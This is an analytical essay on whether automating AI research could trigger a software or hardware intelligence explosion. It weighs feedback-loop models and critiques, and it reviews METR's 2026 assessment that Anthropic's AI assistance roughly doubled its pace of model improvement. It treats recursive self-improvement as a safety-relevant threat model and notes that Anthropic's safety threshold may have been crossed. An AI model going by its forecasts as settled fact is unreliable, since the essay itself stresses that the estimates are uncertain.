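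They estimated $\sigma$ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to staff over that time. The companies bought so much more of it that its share of their research costs rose, as one would expect if compute can replace labour. Their estimate of $\sigma$ is 2.58, well above 1.

Whitfill and Wu's second model measures research compute by the number of near-full-size experiments it can run. Because the largest training runs kept growing, each such experiment became more expensive relative to staff. The companies kept paying for them anyway, which suggests that researchers can't do without them. The model's estimate of $\sigma$ is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

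The data can't settle which model is right. There are only 27 yearly observations, and nobody outside the companies knows how much compute went to research. Whitfill and Wu assumed research compute was always a third of the compute used for training, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. Under that assumption, the number of full-size experiments a company could run never changed, and they acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. The one-third figure may also be far off, because Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, nine times as much as the final training runs.

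In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Eth and Davidson reply to the bottleneck argument. Better algorithms have reduced the compute needed for experiments as well as training runs, so a fixed stock of chips can run more and more experiments. Their reply holds if an experiment only has to reach a fixed level of performance, but not if researchers must test each idea with nearly as much compute as the largest training run uses, since better algorithms don't change how many runs of that size the chips can do.

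How severely compute limits AI research depends a lot on how small a useful experiment can be. If results from a run a thousandth of the full size also hold at full size, a company can test 1,000 ideas with the compute needed for one full-size run. Machines that were better than people at drawing conclusions from small runs would reduce the need for compute further. Researchers would need more compute to test methods that help only at large scale.

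### Ideas that get harder to find

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked. The easy fish go first, and each later catch takes longer. He notes that in medicine, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research paid for more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s. He also cites evidence that the research effort needed to keep transistor counts doubling every two years rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad argues that the difficulty comes from the problems rather than the people working on them, so artificial researchers would face it too.

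He is probably right, but progress wouldn't necessarily slow. The calculation of $r$ already allows for ideas becoming harder to find, since even with $r = 2$ each doubling takes 41% more work than the last. In Thorstad's own chip example, transistor counts doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled about four times, so $r$ was around 5. Chip research became much harder and still had returns far above the threshold. Progress didn't accelerate, because the researchers were people and better chips didn't add more of them.

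Thorstad has a better argument about how long high returns can last. He disputes the hypothesis that growth will continue until machines are as far beyond people as people are beyond mice. In one model by Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad thinks such claims need extraordinary evidence, and that Chalmers's example of Alan Turing falls well short of it. The example covers only one moment in history. It also wrongly equates intelligence with design ability, since some of Turing's contemporaries were presumably more intelligent than he was but couldn't have designed a computer.

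Both sides use the history of world population. Davidson and colleagues treat it as a case of $r$ above 1, because successive doublings took about 1,100, 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. A larger population had more farmers, but also more people to invent better ways of farming. Thorstad points out that a well-known 1960 paper extended this trend to an infinite population in 2026. It is now late 2026, and the world has a little more than 8 billion people. The accelerating curve fit many centuries of population growth well, but stopped fitting within a generation of the forecast.

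Davidson and colleagues agree that acceleration is always one part of an S-shaped curve. The disagreement is about how much progress happens before growth slows. For example, if $r$ were 2 after the first doubling and fell by 0.5 with each doubling after that, five doublings would take 12, 8.5, 6.7, 6.7 and 13.5 months. Efficiency would rise 32-fold in about four years, and growth would already be slowing. That would be a huge change for the AI industry, but far smaller than the gap between people and mice.

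Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. Exponential growth in computing has brought only linear gains in chess ratings, weather forecasts and protein folding. The number of transistors on the best chips grew by a factor of 33 million between 1972 and 2022, and hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. Ord replies that chess ratings are logarithmic. Every 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds.

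The condition on $r$ avoids the problem because it concerns only how much research the chips can do, not intelligence. Ord says the usual models describe a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion. But these models can't show that the labour would produce something far more intelligent than a person. A billion competent researchers might find a way to build such a machine, or they might run out of ideas first.

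### Data, and methods that need scale

A shortage of data could weaken the link between efficiency and capability. Better data accounts for much of what researchers measure as algorithmic progress. According to Cunningham and colleagues, filtering web text seems to be a one-time gain for a company, but data for later stages of training may be easier to expand. AI models could write new practice tasks for later models.

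Since that works best where a program can check the answers, an acceleration might be narrow. Models could rapidly become better at mathematics, programming and speeding up algorithms while improving slowly at work that nobody can score automatically. The software loop needs only the abilities that help with AI research. If those are the checkable ones, progress in algorithmic efficiency could accelerate with little effect on the rest of the economy.

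The feedback loop could also stall if AI can improve only some parts of training. Suppose training a model takes two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Reducing that process's compute a thousandfold would cut the total by only about half. Progress would look explosive for a while, then stop until somebody improved the other process. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt.

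Some methods help more at large scale, which casts doubt on the estimates of $r$. Chips are fixed during a software explosion, but the historical estimates come from years in which companies kept buying more. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates the problem with invented numbers. A company trains a model with $10^{25}$ operations in 2025 and another with $3 \times 10^{25}$ in 2026. Its 2025 methods would have needed $10^{26}$ operations to match the second model, so efficiency seems to have risen 3.3-fold. But if the company had stayed at $10^{25}$ operations in 2026, its 2025 methods would have needed only $2.5 \times 10^{25}$ to match the result, a 2.5-fold gain.

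Davidson expects the correction to be small, because he thinks companies compare methods every few months and compute doesn't grow much in between. In this example, though, it would reduce an $r$ of 1.2 to about 0.9. The numbers are made up and the real correction may be smaller. But the central estimate is so close to the threshold that even a modest correction could determine whether the loop accelerates. Davidson asks companies to publish how their new methods perform at the previous year's scale, which would show how large the correction should be.

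Companies may also have found methods that need scale because they had large amounts of compute. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a machine trying to improve itself with a fixed supply of chips would look for methods that work well in small runs, as university laboratories do now. Past progress would then be a poor guide to how much improvement the machine could find.

### A loop that runs on money

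If a company reinvests a model's earnings in chips at a constant profit margin, its compute grows at a steady rate. Growth can accelerate if the company uses the extra chips to train a larger model with the same recipe, and the larger model earns more per unit of compute. This can happen even if the model has no knowledge of AI research.

Suppose revenue grows as a power $m$ of the company's stock of training compute $T$, and the company spends a fixed share of it on chips at constant prices. Then

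$$\frac{dT}{dt} = sT^m$$

where $s$ is a constant. The growth rate of compute is $sT^{m-1}$, which rises with $T$ if $m$ is greater than 1. Doubling the compute must therefore more than double the revenue. In the notation of Cunningham and colleagues, the condition is

$$\varepsilon_{Y,C}\,(\varepsilon_{C,T} + \varepsilon_{C,D}) > 1$$

where $\varepsilon_{Y,C}$ is the response of revenue to capability, and $\varepsilon_{C,T}$ and $\varepsilon_{C,D}$ are the responses of capability to training compute and to data, which the company can also buy. With $m = 1.2$, the compute would double in 12 months, then 10.4, then 9.1. This loop can meet the strictest definition of an intelligence explosion without any self-redesign.

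Scaling laws don't rule out an explosion. Each tenfold increase in compute may bring the same modest gain in capability, but the feedback loop depends on what customers will pay for that gain. Going from a model that can almost do an engineer's job to one that can do it may be worth far more than any earlier gain of the same size.

Cunningham and colleagues leave the measurement of this loop to future work, but we can estimate it roughly. If we set data aside, revenue has to rise by about 15% for each point on Epoch AI's index to produce an explosion, the same threshold as for research productivity. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, while the best reasoning models have gained about 14 points a year. Revenue has therefore grown about 8% per point, which gives the loop a strength of about 0.5.

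So the money loop seems too weak to accelerate by itself. But when several loops run at once, their strengths add up. The software loop at 0.56 and the money loop at about 0.5 total slightly more than 1, even before counting the extra chips that the money would buy for experiments. This isn't good evidence that an acceleration has started. The software figure is probably too high, and revenue may have risen partly because customers were still discovering what existing models could do. Still, two loops that are each too weak to accelerate alone could accelerate together, and a calculation that covers only software would leave out this possibility.

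Most of the money that AI companies spend comes from investors rather than customers. This could strengthen the loop, since investors may respond to a more capable model long before it earns anything, or break it if they lose confidence.

The loop also gets harder to sustain as it grows. One company can buy more chips without changing their price much, but an industry that wants most of the world's chips will push the price up. Its revenue also can't keep growing much faster than the economy unless AI makes the economy grow faster, and there is little sign of that so far. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten said AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. Local opposition also limits growth, and led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

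### Chips, factories and the length of a cycle

The price of chips would matter less if AI could help make them. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes a software loop from two hardware loops. In the chip-technology loop, AI takes over the research that makes chips better. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots build and run the factories, as well as the mines and machines that supply them. Both hardware loops can work even if the AI's software doesn't improve, because more and better chips allow larger training runs and more copies of the AI.

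| Loop | Main delay | Chance of accelerating alone | Room for growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a model | 50% | $10^{12}$ times |
| Chip technology | Many months to adapt factories and produce the new chips | 65% | $10^{6}$ times |
| Chip production | Years to build factories | 80% | $10^{5}$ times |

Davidson and colleagues expect AI to automate the loops in roughly this order, with each loop continuing after the next begins. A software explosion would need only the first loop, an "AI-technology" explosion the first two, and a "full-stack" explosion all three. They estimate a 75% chance that an AI-technology explosion would accelerate and a 90% chance that a full-stack explosion would. The later explosions are more likely to accelerate because the loops' values of $r$ add up, but they would start more slowly.

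For chip technology, the team starts from the historical value of about 5. It reduces this to 3, because thinking is only part of what chip research needs, and doubles it to 6, because better chips also allow more capable models. It then lowers the figure to 4 because the easy improvements are running out. An $r$ of 4 is far above 1, yet the team gives acceleration only a 65% chance, partly because many experts think current chips are approaching their physical limits. Thorstad notes that transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom.

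The case for chip production is simpler. If robots can build everything needed to make more robots and chips, doubling the number of robots doubles the output of both, so $r$ is at least about 1. Improvements in the robots raise $r$, and scarce materials lower it. The weak point is the assumption that robots can build everything needed, because nobody has robots that can run the whole supply chain from mine to chip.

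The estimates of room for growth are guesses about physical limits. For software, the team supposes that the first AI to match the best humans takes $10^{29}$ operations to train, whereas a person learns with about $10^{24}$. That leaves a factor of 100,000 before machines learn as efficiently as people, and the team guesses another factor of ten million might be possible beyond that. The limit for chips comes from the minimum energy that ordinary computation must use, and the limit for production comes from the energy available on Earth. Collecting all the sun's output would raise the production limit another billionfold.

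Even with so much room, each pass through a feedback loop takes time. In the worked example with $r = 2$, the fifth doubling takes three months, about as long as training a new model. Later doublings would require improvements to feed back into research faster than anyone can train a model to use them.

Ord shows that if each cycle takes at least some minimum time, capability can't become infinite by any given date, because only a limited number of cycles can happen before then and each adds a finite amount, however large. Growth could still be faster than exponential if every cycle brought a larger percentage gain than the last. Ord finds it more plausible that automation would shorten the cycles to some minimum, and that progress would then continue at a fast but steady exponential rate before levelling off. Some loops are very short, such as an agent rewriting the code around its own model,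 but he expects them to run out of improvements quickly if nothing else changes.

Burtsev's model gives a similar speed limit. His "reproduction number" compares the strength of feedback with how quickly research gets harder. If this number is 2 and a cycle takes three months, an extra gain can double no faster than every three months, even with unlimited research effort. If it is 1.1, the same doubling takes at least 22 months, which would be hard to tell apart from ordinary progress.

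Davidson and colleagues suggest that effective compute might eventually double every day or so, about 100 times as fast as in recent years. As evidence that factories could grow this fast, they note that a population of fruit flies, each with a small brain, can double in days. They admit that artificial machines may not be able to make general-purpose chips as quickly as flies make brains. The example shows that similarly fast growth is physically possible, but not that engineers could achieve it.

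Growth in effective compute also overstates how much capability would change. Davidson and colleagues calculate that each jump as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 has required about a 1,000-fold increase in effective compute. If that relationship continued, a software explosion that reached its estimated limit would produce about four such jumps. In one of the team's scenarios, the software loop quickly produces only the first jump, and the next comes only after better chips and new factories.

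## Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research

The software loop can only start if AI makes AI research more productive. In August 2026 Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that Anthropic was less sure of this in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though the true factor could plausibly exceed two. METR, which read the private version, calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

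### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes METR's own description, which also lists data on pretraining and reinforcement learning, as well as forecasts for a future model. The staff did not ask to try any unreleased models. METR took no payment apart from free use of Claude, and disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic.

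Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase in speed by October 2026, but thought that other factors had mattered a lot when the acceleration began in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

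For now, AI mainly helps people do research. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI working on its own can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training a model, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

The doubling surprised several people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. This makes it less likely that the team just found what it was looking for.

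Readers can examine the trend in benchmark scores, but they can't check the 80% figure or most of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic told METR that it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The missing material includes forecasts, estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's co-founders, agreed that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He also agreed with many of the conclusions, and wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was hard to say by how much.

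### How firm is the doubling?

The public part of the case uses Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. In METR's main analysis, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% confidence interval, from 1.5 to 2.8, covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR also tried other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, and most fit the data about equally well.

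| Basis | Pace compared with the earlier trend |
|---|---|
| METR, Anthropic's models | 1.9 times |
| METR, other assumptions about task difficulty | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR, models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| dprkay, a one-off jump and then a steeper slope | about 1.6 times |

The result in the second row arises because capability has no natural unit, so spacing the scores differently can make the same models appear to be barely accelerating. METR offers two explanations for the third row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

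The last row is from dprkay (2026), a LessWrong user who redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform*. Claude Mythos Preview scored much higher than earlier models, so a single jump might explain part of the apparent change in pace. METR argued that a jump alone doesn't explain the change. dprkay found that a jump followed by a slope about 1.6 times as steep as before fits quite well, and suspects that progress was about 1.5 times as fast as before for much of 2026 and only recently became twice as fast.

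On dprkay's graphs the recent trend is about 29 points a year, so the earlier one must have been about 15. These rates are consistent with the average of 22 points a year between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Fable 5 in June 2026. Comparing only those two models misses the break in October 2025, which is halfway between their releases, because eight months at 15 points a year followed by eight months at 29 also average 22.

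Since June, however, Anthropic's released models have gained only about 23 points a year, so the full doubling depends on internal models. Mowshowitz reports that adding the latest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Lifland (2026) points out in *Seth Lifland's Shortform* that Anthropic has since mentioned an internal model that scores 186.3, while its best public model scores 179.4. At 29 points a year, that gap is about 12 weeks of progress.

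### A late start on reinforcement learning

Even if the pace did double, AI assistance may not be the reason. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic's speed-up in late 2025 came from large-scale reinforcement learning, as OpenAI's did in 2024. If coding agents had caused a second doubling on top of that one, the leading edge of the field should now be moving at about four times its original pace, but it is not moving that fast.

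METR partly agrees with nostalgebraist, since it also gives non-AI factors a large role in late 2025. They disagree about why the faster pace has continued. METR's finding on training compute doesn't settle this by itself, because a company can move chips from pretraining to reinforcement learning without increasing the total any faster than before. But METR saw how much compute went to each kind of training, so its staff could check nostalgebraist's explanation much better than outsiders can, and their 80% is some evidence against it.

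Anthropic's future pace could provide a public test of whether its acceleration came from a late start on reinforcement learning or from AI assistance. The blog post *METR Time Horizons* predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of spending on compute and could no longer grow so quickly. Anthropic's pace should eventually fall back if the late start was the cause, but hold or keep rising as the assistants improve if AI assistance was. The answer may take a while to show, because OpenAI's faster pace after 2024 also lasted well over a year.

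### Faster researchers use more chips

Another rival explanation is that AI helped, but much of the faster progress came from more chips. Denain and Wu, writing for Epoch AI, distinguish the final training run from the work leading up to it, such as running experiments, generating synthetic data and training unreleased models. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but a company could also have sped up its progress by giving its researchers more compute for experiments.

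Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that Anthropic had a strong incentive to do this. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more. Every extra experiment needs chips. Tadepalli uses a formula of Greenblatt's, in which

$$\text{software progress} \propto (\text{labour})^{0.55} \times (\text{research compute})^{0.45}$$

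If AI makes researchers four times as productive and nothing else changes, progress speeds up by a factor of $4^{0.55}$, or 2.1. If the company also quadruples their research compute, progress speeds up fourfold. On a logarithmic scale, labour then accounts for 55% of the gain and compute for 45%. METR attributes 80% of the acceleration to AI. Splitting that 80% in the same proportions attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI and 36% to compute.

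Tadepalli infers the growth in research compute from Anthropic's incentives, which is the weak point of the argument. Chips are scarce, and those used for experiments can't serve customers or train the next model. If research compute had grown only 1.5-fold while researchers became four times as productive, labour would account for about 81% of the gain instead of 55%. The public doesn't know the actual growth, though Anthropic does. Halfway through METR's assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capability and safety work.

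METR and Tadepalli may also be answering different questions. If Anthropic bought the extra chips only because AI gave its researchers more ideas to test, there would have been no acceleration without AI, and METR could reasonably credit AI with all of it. Tadepalli's split is more useful for predicting what would happen if the number of chips stayed fixed, because the part of the acceleration that came from adding chips would stop.

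The difference matters for Anthropic's safety policy, which sets a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. As Cotra (2026) summarises it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and the cause must plausibly be AI rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs. Anthropic has told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its assessment of Anthropic, thinks the company has already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that models from as early as July had crossed the company's early warning threshold, but agrees that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

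If the pace doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old rate. With Tadepalli's figure of 44%, AI raised it to 1.44 times the old rate. So whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold depends partly on how the company counts the chips it added because of AI.

### What Anthropic's own figures measure

According to an Anthropic securities filing that Infobae reported on in October 2026, Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, and engineers contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. These figures measure the amount of code, but they don't show how much of it was useful or how long people spent telling Claude what to write and checking the result.

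Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives an earlier count of eight times as much code per engineer per day in the second quarter of 2026, but calls it "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". If both counts used the same method and a similar baseline, output rose more than fivefold in a single quarter, but nothing suggests that research sped up nearly that much.

AI makes it easy to write code that nobody would have bothered to write before. For this reason, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed in October 2025 that even engineers who get 90% of their code from AI are probably less than twice as productive. Some of the code is also not good enough to use. In one of its *Notes* from March 2026, METR reported that project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI agents' code it examined, although all of that code had passed the automatic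 tests in a standard benchmark.

In a July 2026 note for METR estimating the effect of an eightfold increase in code, Thomas Kwa concluded that coding agents plausibly make individual Anthropic researchers more than twice as productive. The gain depends heavily on the rest of the job, as a simplified calculation shows for a case where coding is a third of the work. If extra code can partly compensate for a shortage of everything else, eight times the code might double output, since $8^{1/3} = 2$. If every project needs fixed amounts of coding and other work, even instant coding would raise output by only 50%.

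Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, compared with under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind the estimate, so it depends on Claude's judgement of who was leading. The estimate also measures Claude's share of the work, not of the results, so Claude could lead a quarter of all projects and still have little to do with the few that matter most.

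If Claude had taken over 26% of a fixed amount of work without using any human time, the whole job would have been finished about 1.35 times as fast. The true effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with the work that people lead, or smaller, because supervision takes time. Claude's share has risen sharply since February. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extended the trend and projected that Claude would lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. But his projection relies on only six months of data and assumes that the last parts of the job are no harder to automate than the first.

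### Working backwards from a doubling

In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic's staff reported even bigger gains, saying the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. In May, it had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, its framing and its coarse questions. People can also misjudge their own speed. In a METR trial in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. In a separate survey, METR distinguished the speed people gain from the value of what they produce.

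Still, a twelvefold gain for researchers and a doubling in the pace of capability could both be right. Cotra works backwards from the doubling:

1. Capability grows through better methods and through more training compute, and AI assistance speeds up only the methods. If methods normally supply between half and two-thirds of the growth, they have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the total to double. Cotra uses 2 to 3 times, since some of the acceleration may not come from AI.
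2. Finding better methods takes experiments as well as people. If the two matter equally and the compute for experiments grows no faster than before, researchers' productivity has to rise by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more productivity still, perhaps 10 times as much as before.

This estimate fits the polls surprisingly well, but it depends on several rough assumptions, so the match isn't strong evidence. Tadepalli disagrees with the second step. If Anthropic increased research compute in line with productivity, researchers would have needed only a twofold to threefold gain at that step. Greenblatt was also sceptical of smaller claims. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he took a fourfold gain to mean that AI was as useful as having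 every employee think, write and attend meetings at four times normal speed, and he thought it very unlikely that Anthropic had reached this.

### A contest that anyone can check

The NanoGPT speedrun is a contest in which each improvement is public. Contestants train a language model the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a fixed loss on web text as fast as they can on eight chips. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, making it about 31 times faster. In April 2026, METR classified each record by how original the idea was and where it came from.

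The official history credited AI agents with four records at that point, so the contest was still overwhelmingly human, although the human contributors may have had help from AI. Some ideas were new, such as Muon, a rule for adjusting a network's parameters that the makers of the large models GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2 later adopted. Others came from published papers or software. One contributor made training 30% faster mostly by switching to a newly released library.

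Shallow and moderate ideas, such as changing a setting or adapting a known technique, together made training about 21 times faster. Since the gains multiply, the deeper ideas supplied only the remaining factor of about 1.5. This is encouraging for automating research, because agents are best at tuning and adapting known techniques. But contributors were still finding deeper ideas near the end of the period. Muon also mattered far beyond the contest, which is usually not true of a setting tuned for one small network.

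The contest probably makes research look easier to automate than it is at a company like Anthropic. An agent gets a clear score within minutes, and it may have read about a useful idea in its training data instead of thinking of it. The records also leave out failed attempts, so nobody can compare how many ideas people and agents tried for each success. And four records are too few to show a trend, especially because agents have improved a lot since April.

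### The quantity that feedback needs

More code, more experiments and better ideas can each speed up research, but by different amounts. Suppose a team can write the code for 10 experiments a week, has enough chips to run 20, and finds an improvement in one experiment out of 50. An agent that writes code ten times as fast only doubles the team's progress, because the team still can't run more than 20 experiments a week. An agent that picks better experiments, so that one in 10 succeeds, multiplies the team's progress by five without extra code or chips.

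Models of feedback need an estimate of how much more useful research gets done each time AI becomes more capable. The Slack polls allow a rough one. The baseline is again Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 140 on Anthropic's index and predates any clear speedup of engineers by AI. The best internal model in October 2026 probably scored between 176 and 186. If it really made researchers 12 times as productive, each point added between 5.5% and 7% to their productivity. A self-sustaining acceleration would need 15% per point on Cunningham and colleagues' main assumptions, but only 7% if algorithmic efficiency is rising tenfold a year.

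Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. A doubled pace alone doesn't show that the acceleration will compound, because Anthropic was also adding people and chips. One researcher METR interviewed said hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speed-up.

Anthropic could measure AI's contribution more directly by giving randomly chosen research teams only last year's models for two months. It would keep every team's share of the chips the same and count how many of each team's ideas still worked in larger training runs. The company would lose some progress because the teams with old models would fall behind, but it would learn how much its newest models contribute when chips are held fixed.
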